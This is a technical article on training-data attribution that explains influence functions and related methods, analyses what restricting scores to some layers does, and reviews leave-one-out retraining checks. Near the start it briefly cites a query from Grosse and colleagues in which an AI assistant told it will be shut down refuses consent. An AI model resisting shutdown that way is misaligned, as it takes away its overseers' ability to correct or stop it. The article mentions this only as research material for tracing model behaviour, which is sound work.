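# Checking layer-restricted training-data attribution against retraining

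## Attribution scores, layer restriction and what a retraining check is

Training-data attribution gives each example in a model's training set a score for its effect on one chosen output of the trained model. The aim is to find how that output would differ if the model had been trained without the example. Retraining without the example measures this directly, but requires one training run per example. Attribution methods instead estimate it, mostly from gradients of the existing model. Even the estimate takes a lot of compute on large models, so practitioners often calculate it from only some of the layers. These layer-restricted scores are not guaranteed to still predict the effect of retraining.

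Attribution starts from a query, which is the input and output whose origin in the training data someone wants to trace. One query in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) pairs a prompt telling an AI assistant that it is about to be shut down with a completion in which the assistant refuses consent. Grosse and colleagues reduce the query to a single number, the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. For an image classifier, the number may be the loss on a test image. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) calls this number the model output function, and defines an attribution method as anything that returns one real-valued score per training example for it. Using a single number narrows the original question somewhat, because a score for the log-probability of one fixed completion estimates how much less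 likely that completion would have been without the training example, but not what the model would have written instead.

### The influence function

The best-known estimate comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it to deep learning. Suppose one training example $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the average training loss. The trained weights $\theta$ shift slightly, and so does the measured output $f$. The influence of $z$ is the rate of that shift as $\epsilon$ goes to zero:

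$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $L(z,\theta)$ is the loss on the example and $H$ is the curvature of the average training loss. Removing $z$ from a set of $n$ examples amounts to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in the output is $-I(z)/n$. If $f$ is a log-probability, a positive score marks an example that made the completion more likely. (Papers that measure the query by its loss often drop the minus sign, which keeps positive scores for helpful examples.)

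The formula is easiest to read from the right. The training gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ gives the direction and strength of the example's push on every weight, and it is small when the model already fits the example well. The inverse curvature $H^{-1}$ converts this push into a movement of the weights. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the whole training set, and it measures how sharply that loss curves upwards in each direction. The same push moves the weights much further in a flat direction than in a sharply curved one, where moving them would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. Finally, the query gradient $\nabla f(\theta)$ converts this movement into a change in the measured output.

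The middle factor, which accounts for curvature, is the hardest to compute, but leaving it out can give misleading scores. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images against one test image of a 7. Without the curvature, every training 7 was scored as helpful and every 1 as harmful, when many of the harmful images were in fact 7s.

Their derivation assumes that training has reached the unique minimum of a convex loss. Neural networks break that assumption, so $H$ may have no inverse or have negative eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues therefore use $G + \lambda I$ instead of $H$. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a curvature matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and the damping $\lambda$ is a positive constant that makes the sum invertible.

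### Making the scores affordable

One obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix, which has $p^2$ entries for a model with $p$ weights, or $10^{18}$ for a billion weights. Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Iterative solvers avoid forming the matrix, but they often need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much compute as a gradient. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) found influence functions with such solvers infeasible on networks of only 5 to 13 million weights in the benchmark for *dattri*, an open-source attribution library.

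The other obstacle is the training gradients. A search of the whole training set needs one for every example, and each has as many entries as the model has weights, which takes about 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model at half precision. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, estimate that computing them all costs about as much as one epoch of training, often more than $1 million for a large language model.

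Four methods come up repeatedly in this literature, and they cut these costs in different places.

TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), does not use curvature. It takes the dot product of the training gradient and the query gradient at several saved checkpoints, multiplies each by the learning rate and adds them up. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that relying on a selection of checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

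In TRAK, Park and colleagues approximate the trained network by a linear model in the network's gradients, for which there is already a good formula for the effect of removing one example. They first shrink the gradients by random projection, and they average over several independently trained networks.

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, compresses the curvature matrix. It sets the curvature between different layers to zero and approximates each layer's block using two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the block's eigenvalues. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while EK-FAC stores about 50 million. Grosse and colleagues used it on models of up to 52 billion parameters.

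LoGRA, a method from Choe and colleagues, compresses each layer's gradient without forming it in full. A layer's gradient is a sum of products between its inputs and the signals that flow back through its outputs, so LoGRA projects those two short vectors and multiplies the results. It saves the projected gradients to disk once and searches them for each new query. For Llama3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of text, the saved gradients took up 3.5 TB.

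TracIn differs from the other three in its aim as well as in the computation it needs. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), an earlier survey, separates it from methods that define influence by changes to the training set. TracIn keeps the data fixed and follows the model through training, crediting each example with the fall in the query's loss at the steps that used it. Garima and colleagues consider dropping one example and retraining to be the worse counterfactual when the data contain near copies, because deleting one copy probably changes nothing even though the copies together matter. A retraining check therefore tests TracIn against a standard its inventors did not choose, but it is still fair where people use the scores to delete data, as Vitel and Chhabra (2025) do in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*.

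### Which layers people keep

Layer restriction is cruder than any of these methods, and people combine it with all kinds of scores. A projection keeps a blurred version of every layer that goes into it. Restriction keeps the chosen layers and throws the rest away. The saving is large: a layer with a thousandth of the model's weights needs a thousandth of the gradient storage and a curvature matrix a millionth of the size. The usual choices are these:

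- The last layer only. Garima and colleagues found the Hessian of a whole ResNet-56 image classifier prohibitively expensive, so they computed influence functions on its last layer, copying a set-up from Koh and Liang. They restricted TracIn to the last layer in the same experiment.
- Word embeddings only. These are the first weights of a language model, one vector per vocabulary entry. Vitel and Chhabra trace this choice to Yeh and colleagues (2022), who argued from the cancellation effect: on some weights the gradients of individual examples are large but sum to a small net change, which is said to make scores from those weights less informative. One version of the embedding score uses only the tokens that the training example and the query share.
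- MLP layers only. A transformer alternates attention layers, which pass information between tokens, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues scored the MLP weights and treated everything else as fixed. They did it for simplicity, noting that MLP weights are the majority and that earlier work had located factual knowledge there, and they conceded that it probably misses some influence.
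- Adapter weights only. In LoRA fine-tuning, developers freeze the model and train small low-rank matrices beside its weights. Choe and colleagues name DataInf and LESS as methods that compute influence through LoRA, and point out that this works only for fine-tuning data.
- Selected attention layers. Vitel and Chhabra divided their models into embeddings, four groups of attention layers and the classification head, and came out in favour of the middle attention layers. They also report that the field has little consensus on which layers are best.

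Most of the layer restrictions in this list were chosen to save computing resources. Any further reasons concern where a model stores facts or how gradients add up, and neither is evidence about retraining. Researchers' choices also don't always match their stated views. Choe and colleagues write that influence on a subset of layers is not enough to capture the overall influence of a training example, citing Grosse and colleagues among others. Yet the simplified code they published for their language-model experiment registers only the linear layers inside the MLP blocks, and Grosse and colleagues also scored only MLP weights.

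### Retraining as the standard of comparison

One way to judge attribution scores is to read the top-ranked examples and see whether they look relevant. Park and colleagues call this often subjective and unreliable. Two images can look alike even if the first had little effect on how the model treats the second. Another way is to test the scores on a practical task. Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of their training images and counted how many of them TracIn ranked near the top. This is a reasonable test of a tool for finding label errors, but a method could pass it without predicting how a deletion would affect any particular query.

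A retraining check goes back to the original question. The experimenter changes the training data, trains again, measures the query's output and compares it with what the scores predicted. How well the two agree is the scores' counterfactual fidelity. The literature uses three targets for the comparison:

- Leave-one-out retraining removes a single example and records the change in the query's output.
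- Subset retraining produces many models, each from a random part of the data. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between their real outputs and the outputs that summed attribution scores predict.
- The proximal Bregman response function is a substitute for retraining from scratch. It starts from the trained weights, gives one example a different weight and optimises under a penalty for moving far. This is closer to what an influence function computes for a neural network, and further from the question about the missing document.

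Real retraining takes so much compute that it limits what anyone can check. Deng and colleagues trained 5,000 models to get leave-one-out results for a logistic regression on handwritten digits, and another 5,000 for a small neural network on the same data. Choe and colleagues chose benchmarks where it was feasible to retrain up to 1,800 times, and the largest model among them was GPT-2. These models are far smaller than the ones whose outputs people most want to trace.

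### Full and partial retraining

An experimenter can check layer-restricted scores against either full or partial retraining on the changed data. Full retraining updates every weight, while partial retraining updates only the chosen layers and keeps the rest frozen at their values in the original model.

In theory, a layer-restricted influence function estimates the effect of partial retraining. If the formula contains only the gradients and curvature of the last layer, its derivation treats everything below as constant. Garima and colleagues describe the lower layers "as frozen". Partial and full retraining can give very different results. If a document contains the only occurrences of a rare name, full retraining without it leaves the model with a largely untrained embedding for that name. Retraining only the last layer keeps the embedding learned from the document, so the document still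 affects the output after its removal. A last-layer score could therefore predict the effect of partial retraining perfectly but fail to predict the effect of full retraining.

The two kinds of retraining are the same when the original fine-tuning run trained only the LoRA adapter matrices and the question is about fine-tuning data, because the other weights were frozen during that run. In other cases, only full retraining matches the question about the document, because it would have been missing from the training of every layer.

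A test of layer restriction should measure whether a score from some of the layers predicts full retraining of the model as well as a score from all the layers does. Agreement between the two scores doesn't show this, because the all-layer score is itself an estimate and sometimes a bad one. On the small digit network of Deng and colleagues, none of the methods they tested predicted leave-one-out retraining well. A restricted score could match a bad all-layer score and be just as bad, or differ from it and be better. It can be better because leaving out a layer removes any error introduced by the curvature approximation there, along with some signal. A direct test computes both scores for the same model and queries, then compares each with the same set of fully retrained models.

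## What leaving out layers does to an influence score

Dropping layers changes an influence score in two ways. The dropped layers no longer contribute their own terms, which is the effect people usually have in mind. The terms of the remaining layers also change, because the curvature matrix connects the layers to each other. A toy network with two weights is enough to show that either effect can reverse the ranking of two training examples.

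Let $r$ be the gradient of the loss on a training example and $q$ the gradient of the query's loss. The score is then $q^\top H^{-1} r$, and a positive score marks a helpful example. $H$ stands for whichever curvature matrix the method uses, damping included. Now sort the weights into those of the kept layers, $K$, and those of the dropped layers, $D$:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} H_{KK} & H_{KD} \\ H_{DK} & H_{DD} \end{pmatrix}$$

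The off-diagonal block $H_{KD}$ measures how much a change in the dropped weights alters the slope of the training loss along the kept ones. The full score depends on all four blocks of $H$, but the restricted score, $q_K^\top H_{KK}^{-1} r_K$, uses only $H_{KK}$.

### The inverse of a block is not the block of the inverse

Anyone who computes a restricted score cuts $H_{KK}$ out of the curvature matrix and then inverts it. Finding the kept layers' part of the full score would take the same two steps in the opposite order: invert the whole matrix, then cut out the block. The results differ. By a standard identity of linear algebra, the kept block of the inverse is $S^{-1}$, where

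$$S = H_{KK} - H_{KD}\,H_{DD}^{-1}\,H_{DK}$$

$H_{KK}$ is the curvature of the loss along the kept weights when the dropped weights are held fixed. $S$, called the Schur complement, is the curvature along the kept weights when the dropped weights adjust to minimize the loss. Letting them adjust can reduce the curvature but never increase it, so the same push from a training example generally moves the kept weights further.

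Written out in blocks, the full score is

$$q^\top H^{-1} r = q_D^\top H_{DD}^{-1} r_D + \left(q_K - H_{KD}H_{DD}^{-1}q_D\right)^\top S^{-1} \left(r_K - H_{KD}H_{DD}^{-1}r_D\right)$$

The first term depends only on the dropped layers. The second has the same form as the restricted score, except that $S$ replaces $H_{KK}$ and both gradients include a correction for the dropped layers. If the coupling is zero, the corrections vanish and the restricted score equals the full score without the first term. Otherwise, the two scores have no such simple relation.

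TracIn doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use a curvature matrix. A dot product of two gradients is a sum over weights, so it splits exactly into one term per layer, and leaving out a layer removes only that layer's term.

### Where additive layer scores come from

Arguments about which layers are best tend to assume that each layer has a score of its own and that these scores add up to the total. For influence functions, Grosse and colleagues give the formula behind that assumption:

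$$q^\top (\hat{G} + \lambda I)^{-1} r = \sum_{\ell} q_\ell^\top (\hat{G}_\ell + \lambda I)^{-1} r_\ell$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the weight matrices that Grosse and colleagues score, and $\hat{G}_\ell$ is EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature within matrix $\ell$. They note that the score splits into layers because EK-FAC sets the curvature between layers to zero. With the true inverse, the sum would also include terms that pair the query gradient in one layer with the training gradient in another, which couldn't be assigned to a single layer. For their largest models, they also divide the curvature within each layer into smaller blocks to save memory.

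Vitel and Chhabra write that the Hessian for a cross-entropy loss is block-diagonal, with one block per layer, and derive from this that influence is an aggregate of per-layer values. But the block-diagonal structure is an approximation, not a property of the loss.

Newer methods for language models still leave out the curvature coupling between layers. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three on GPT-2-type models. GradSim uses no curvature. TrackStar uses a block-diagonal matrix built from compressed gradients. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction and has the same zero blocks between layers. So when people compare a restricted score with an "all-layer" score, the all-layer score usually omits the coupling already.

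### A network with two weights

Take a network with two layers of one weight each, and let the curvature and its inverse be

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three training examples have gradients $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.6, 0.9)$ and $c = (0.6, -0.9)$. The layer-1 score is the product of the first entries of the query and training gradients, divided by 2. The block-diagonal sum adds the corresponding scores for each layer.

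| Query gradient | Training example | Full score | Layer 1 only | Block-diagonal sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | a | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | c | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (1, 1) | a | 0.333 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1) | b | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Leaving out layer 2 changes the ranking for the query with gradient (1, 0), even though that query has no gradient in layer 2. The full score puts $c$ slightly ahead of $a$, while the layer-1 score puts $a$ well ahead of $c$. If $c$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss and layer 2 is held fixed, the weight in layer 1 shifts by $-0.3\epsilon$. If both layers can move, the weight in layer 2 shifts by $+0.8\epsilon$. The loss on the rest of the data is then lowest with the layer-1 weight a further $0.4\epsilon$ down, so that weight shifts by $-0.7\epsilon$ in total. Example $c$ therefore affects the query mostly through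 a layer in which the query has no gradient. For $a$, the effect through layer 2 adds only $-0.17\epsilon$ to a direct shift of $-0.5\epsilon$.

Zero gradients on whole groups of weights do occur in language models. A word's input embedding gets a gradient only from text that contains the word, so a query's gradient is zero on the embeddings of words it doesn't contain, unless the model reuses its input embeddings at the output.

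The block-diagonal sum has the same error as the layer-1 score here. It includes a term for layer 2, but that term is zero because one of its factors is the query gradient in layer 2, which is zero. If an experimenter compared a last-layer EK-FAC score with an all-layer EK-FAC score on such a query, the two would agree perfectly and both would be wrong.

For the query with gradient (1, 1), the layer-1 score wrongly ranks $b$ below $a$ because it omits layer 2, where most of the gradient of $b$ lies. Adding the block-diagonal term for layer 2 corrects the order but makes both scores 1.5 times too high. This happens because the two layers change this query's loss in the same direction, and the block-diagonal calculation moves each layer as far as it would move if the other stayed fixed. Rank correlation would not detect an inflation that is the same for every example, but comparing the predicted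 and actual sizes of the change would.

Damping adds $\lambda$ to both diagonal entries of $H$ and leaves the coupling unchanged, so the coupling matters relatively less. In the toy network, any $\lambda$ above 0.25 makes the full score for the first query rank $a$ above $c$, as the layer-1 score does. A heavily damped full score can therefore agree with a restricted one without either predicting retraining any better.

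### What the restricted score does predict

The layer-1 scores in the table are exact for partial retraining. Measure the two weights $\theta$ from their trained values, and suppose that the training loss is quadratic around that point. Giving an example extra weight $\epsilon$ changes what training minimises to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta^\top H\,\theta + \epsilon\, r^\top \theta$$

Partial retraining holds $\theta_2$ at zero, which leaves $\theta_1^2 + \epsilon r_1 \theta_1$ to minimize. The minimum is at $\theta_1 = -\epsilon r_1/2$, so the query's loss changes by $-\epsilon\, q_1 r_1/2$, which is $-\epsilon$ times the layer-1 score. Extra weight on $a$ lowers the query's loss by $0.5\epsilon$ and extra weight on $c$ lowers it by $0.3\epsilon$, as in the table. When both parameters are trained, the reductions are $0.667\epsilon$ for $a$ and $0.70\epsilon$ for $c$, which are $\epsilon$ times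 the full scores.

The same argument works for any choice of layers, with $H_{KK}$ in place of $H$. In a real network the loss is not quadratic, and the match is exact only when the change in the training example's weight is very small and the model is at a minimum. These are the usual conditions for influence functions. Restricting the layers adds no new conditions, but it changes which retraining experiment the score estimates.

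A restricted EK-FAC score is even further from a retraining result, because EK-FAC also ignores the coupling among the kept layers. The MLP-only score of Grosse and colleagues corresponds to retraining each weight matrix separately, with everything else frozen at its original values, and adding up the resulting changes in the query. In general, no single retraining run gives that sum.

### How strong the coupling is in real networks

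All of this matters little if the coupling is weak. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write it out for the Gauss-Newton Hessian. The block for layers $i$ and $j$ is

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} J_i(x_k)^\top M_k\, J_j(x_k)$$

where $J_i(x_k)$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $x_k$ with respect to the weights of layer $i$, and $M_k$ is the curvature of the loss in those outputs. The block is large when changes in the two layers have similar effects on the outputs. Strong coupling therefore means that one layer can make up for a change in the other, and freezing a layer prevents this.

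There are theoretical reasons to expect weak coupling. Hong and colleagues cite an analysis of networks with one hidden layer, in which a cross-entropy loss multiplies the coupling by factors of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. These factors shrink as predictions become confident. They also cite a proof that in linear models and one-hidden-layer networks at random initialisation, the off-diagonal blocks become negligible relative to the diagonal ones as the number of output classes grows. This is encouraging for language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens, but both results are for very shallow networks.

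Their own measurements are less encouraging for deeper networks. They trained small MLPs on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and retrained about 5,000 models per setting to get linear datamodeling scores. The share of the curvature that lies between layers fell slightly during training but rose strongly with depth. They then went from the true Hessian to K-FAC one approximation at a time and measured how much each one contributed to the total drop in the score. Removing the coupling between layers accounted for 9% of the drop at depth 1, 25% at depth 4 and 26% at depth 8. At depth 8, its share grew from 13% after 10 epochs to 47% after 1,000, though by then the methods' scores were close together and the total drop was smaller.

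Depth may not be the only factor, since those networks were 16 units wide, and networks of depth 1 with 32 to 128 units showed shares between 25% and 47%. The percentages are best read as evidence that the coupling can matter for agreement with retraining, not as estimates for larger models. Hong and colleagues did not test transformers.

For language models, however, the nearest evidence comes from optimisation and suggests that ignoring the coupling between layers matters less. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, trained models of 150 million parameters with updates based on the full Gauss-Newton Hessian. In a second version, they computed the update for each layer with the other layers held fixed and then merged the updates, which is the procedure behind a block-diagonal influence score. The full method reached the target loss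 in 54 steps and the layerwise method in 78, only about 1.4 times as many. SOAP, a strong existing optimiser, needed 292.

This does not carry over directly to attribution. An optimiser recomputes the gradients after every step, so it can correct a step in a slightly wrong direction. An influence function takes only one step, so its errors stay in the score. Abreu and colleagues also searched for the best step length after merging the updates, and had to allow smaller steps for the layerwise version to keep training stable. Adjusting the step length would correct an overshoot like the factor of 1.5 in the toy network, but not the reversed order of $a$ and $c$.

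### When a layer adds more noise than signal

So far, every gradient and curvature entry in the toy network has been exact, so leaving out a layer only removes information about full retraining. Real scores contain errors, so leaving out a layer also removes that layer's errors. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2025) lists inexact curvature, models that have not reached a minimum, and information lost in random projections as sources of error.

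Networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU provide a clean case. As Hong and colleagues point out, the Gauss-Newton Hessian and the true Hessian of such a network agree within each layer, and any difference between them lies in the blocks between layers. Replacing one matrix with the other therefore costs a single-layer score nothing, while an all-layer score with full coupling takes on an error. (Many transformers use smooth activations, for which this is not exactly true.)

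Li and colleagues model the general case. They treat the score from layer $j$ as a noisy measurement of the example's true influence $I$:

$$s_j = \alpha_j I + e_j$$

The sensitivity $\alpha_j$ gives the strength of the signal in that layer, and $e_j$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_j^2$, independent of the noise in other layers. If the final score weights each layer by $w_j$, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance is

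$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j \alpha_j\right)^2 \mathrm{Var}(I)}{\sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2}$$

Suppose layer 1 has a signal of 1, layer 2 has a signal of $k$, and each has a noise variance of 1. The ratio of signal variance to noise variance is then 1 for layer 1 alone. Adding layer 2 with the same weight raises the signal variance to $(1+k)^2$ and doubles the noise variance, so the ratio becomes $(1+k)^2/2$. This is an improvement only if $k$ is greater than $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41. For $k = 0.2$, the ratio falls to 0.72 and the correlation with the true influence falls from 0.71 to 0.65. For $k = 0.5$, the ratio rises to 1.125 and the correlation rises to 0.73.

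This is a reason to weight layers unequally, which doesn't require leaving any out. The best weights in the model of Li and colleagues are proportional to $\alpha_j/\sigma_j^2$. With $k = 0.2$, layer 2 should count a fifth as much as layer 1, and the ratio then rises to 1.04, slightly above that of layer 1 alone. Dropping a layer sets its weight to zero, which is never optimal in this model if the layer carries any signal. It can only improve on giving the layer too much weight. After measuring large differences between layers in an image generator, Li and colleagues learned such weights.

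The number of weak layers also matters. Adding one layer with $k = 0.2$ lowers the ratio to 0.72, but adding fifteen brings it back to exactly 1, because their signals add up faster than their independent noise. With twenty, the sum is better than the strong layer alone. Someone who tests layers one at a time could therefore reject every weak layer, even when adding them all would improve the score.

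The weakest assumption here is that the noise in different layers is independent, since it could be correlated positively or negatively. All the layer gradients for an example come from the same backward pass through the same imperfectly trained model, so some errors are likely to be shared. In the example with $k = 0.5$, a correlation of 0.125 between the two layers' noise is enough to cancel the benefit of the second layer. If the layer terms were instead exact parts of the true influence, each would still differ from a fixed fraction of the total, and the noise model would treat that difference as noise. These differences would cancel in the complete sum, but not if a layer were dropped. The noise model therefore fits approximation errors, but is of little use when layers contribute accurate but different parts of the total.

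It also doesn't identify the noisy layers, and the cancellation effect is no measurement of $\alpha_j$ or $\sigma_j$ either.

### What an experiment has to separate

In theory, a restricted score can therefore predict the effect of full retraining better or worse than an all-layer score. The result depends on how large the dropped layers' own terms are, how strongly those layers are coupled to the kept ones, and what errors they add to the sum. An experimenter can't infer these from the number of weights in a layer or the size of its gradients.

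Comparing both scores with the same fully retrained models shows which is better, but not why. To find out why, the experimenter also needs partial retraining on the same changes to the data. If a restricted score predicts partial retraining well but full retraining badly, the estimate is good and the error comes from freezing the other layers. A better curvature approximation for the kept layers would then not help much. If the score also predicts partial retraining badly, the estimate itself is wrong, for example because of the damping or the missing coupling among the kept layers. On networks small enough to invert the whole curvature matrix, a third score with all the layers and all the coupling would show how much of the remaining error comes from the block-diagonal approximation.

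## Leave-one-out retraining

Leave-one-out (LOO) retraining is the most literal check on an attribution score. The experimenter trains once with an example $z$ and once without it, then compares the query's loss $f$ in the two models. If training on all $n$ examples gives the weights $\hat\theta$ and training without $z$ gives $\theta_{-z}$, the LOO effect is

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) = f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta)$$

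A positive effect means the example helped. To test attribution scores, the experimenter repeats the retraining for many examples and correlates the effects with the scores. Papers usually report a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, or a Spearman correlation, which compares only the rankings.

### From a small reweighting to a removal

To derive the influence function, Koh and Liang work out where the minimum of the average training loss $J$ moves when $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$, the total gradient is zero:

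$$\nabla J(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

At the old minimum $\nabla J$ was zero. After a small shift $\Delta = \theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ it is therefore about $H\Delta$, and the second term is about $\epsilon r$, where $r$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the old weights. Solving for the shift gives $\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} r$. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, and multiplying the shift by the query gradient $q$ gives the predicted effect:

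$$\mathrm{LOO}(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, q^\top H^{-1} r$$

Extrapolating from a tiny $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$ is rarely the main source of error, because $1/n$ is also tiny when there are tens of thousands of examples. The assumption of a single minimum matters more. It holds for logistic regression with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but training a neural network without $z$ may end at a different minimum or not reach one at all.

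For a neural network, the answer also depends on where the second run starts. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cold-start retraining, which restarts from the original random weights, from warm-start retraining, which continues from $\hat\theta$ without $z$. Warm starts take much less compute and are common in this literature. But they begin from weights that $z$ helped to shape, so only a cold start shows what the model would have been like if it had never been trained on $z$.

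### The first tests, and one with only the top layer trained

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression with 7,840 weights, trained on 55,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. They chose a test image that the model misclassified, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted effects on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted effects closely matched the actual effects.

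Their neural-network test was much smaller. They trained a convolutional network (CNN) with 2,616 weights on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps, after which it had still not converged, and added damping of 0.01. For each of the 100 training images with the largest predicted effects, they continued from the trained weights for 30,000 steps without that image. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86. That is a good result for a network that breaks the method's assumptions, but the test used a tiny model, started retraining from the trained weights, and covered only the images predicted to matter most.

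In another of their experiments, full and partial retraining are the same. They took Inception v3, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet photos, froze everything except the last layer, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 images. This amounts to logistic regression on the frozen layers' features, so a last-layer score covers every weight that the training changes.

Koh and Liang give no LOO correlation for this model. They used influence scores to choose pixel changes to training images that were too small to see, and retrained the top layer after each round of changes. Altering one training image flipped the prediction on 335 of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly (57%). Altering ten training images per test image flipped all but one. The scores clearly carried information about what retraining the top layer would do. This is a weaker test than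 a LOO correlation, because an attacker needs only one change that works, while a correlation requires the right order across many examples. The test also doesn't cover networks whose lower layers are trained on the dog and fish images too.

### Correlations in deeper networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, extended the test to larger models and found much less agreement. They began with small networks on the Iris flower data, where they could compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth lowered it too. A crude curvature approximation can't explain these drops, because the Hessian was exact apart from a little damping when it had no inverse.

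For larger image classifiers, they took the 40 training images with the highest scores for a given test image and retrained from the trained weights for 6% of the original number of steps. With weight decay, the Spearman correlations were:

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss test image | MNIST, median-loss test image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss test image | CIFAR-10, median-loss test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
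| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With only 40 examples, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.3, so several of the values for the deeper networks are compatible with no agreement. The effect of weight decay was inconsistent. Without it, the MNIST correlations for the highest-loss image dropped to between 0.11 and 0.35, but the ResNet-18 correlation on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, rose from 0.42 to 0.69.

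Agreement also depended on which training examples were tested. On a small CNN like the one Koh and Liang used, Basu and colleagues confirmed the good agreement for the highest-scoring training images, but found that it fell sharply for images at the 30th percentile of the scores. One would expect this if every measured effect had about the same error, because the error would then matter most where the effects are small.

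Bae and colleagues removed training examples at random, so most removals probably had small effects. They plotted the predicted change in test loss against the actual change for each removed example. The points lay close to the diagonal for logistic regression but not for an MLP. They also calculated correlations for five networks trained on MNIST, with 20 removals each. The Spearman correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 against cold-start retraining, and from −0.51 (VGG13) to 0.58 (AlexNet) against warm-start retraining.

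With only 20 removals, a correlation has to be above about 0.44 or below about −0.44 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The MLP had a cold-start Pearson correlation of −0.55 and a Spearman correlation of 0.01 on the same data, which suggests that a few extreme points produced the negative value. These results are good evidence that the agreement was not strong, but 20 removals are too few to rank the networks. Bae and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to a difference between what the formula computes and what LOO retraining measures, and propose the proximal Bregman response function as a closer target.

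The two papers also disagree about warm starts. Basu and colleagues report similar correlations whether they retrained from scratch or from the trained weights, and they used the trained weights throughout, which takes less compute. Bae and colleagues found that the two kinds of retraining often give very different results. A warm-start result is therefore weak evidence about a model that never saw the example.

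### Small differences that grow during training

Even with no randomness in training, removing one example can have effects that an influence function doesn't predict. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, explain this with a bound on how far two training runs can drift apart. Suppose the runs start from the same weights and see the same batches in the same order, but one of them gives an example slightly different weight. Let $d_t$ be the distance between their weights after $t$ steps. Their argument rests on the inequality

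$$d_{t+1} \le (1 + \eta_t A)\, d_t + \eta_t C \epsilon$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $A$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move, and $C\epsilon$ limits the direct push from the reweighted example. That push is tiny. The first term is the problem, because each step can enlarge the gap left by all the earlier ones. If $\eta_t A$ is 0.01, a gap from the first step could grow about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps.

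This is only an upper limit, so they measured the actual distance. They gave 16 training examples extra weight while training BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews, and did the same for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. In both cases the distance between the parameters grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates, quickly at first and then more slowly.

They then checked how long influence scores stayed accurate. From a saved checkpoint, they reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples by 1/100, continued training, and compared the changes in loss on 16 test examples with the scores. They did this nine times with different examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then quickly fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high (about 0.3 at best for TracIn) and faded more slowly. The effect of a small reweighting from a checkpoint, with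 identical batches, should be easier to predict than the effect of removing an example and training from scratch.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that LOO retraining is the wrong test, and that influence functions should have to predict only a limited number of fine-tuning steps. That is a reasonable way to check whether the formula has been computed properly, but it doesn't show what a model would do if a document had been missing from the start, which depends on the whole of training.

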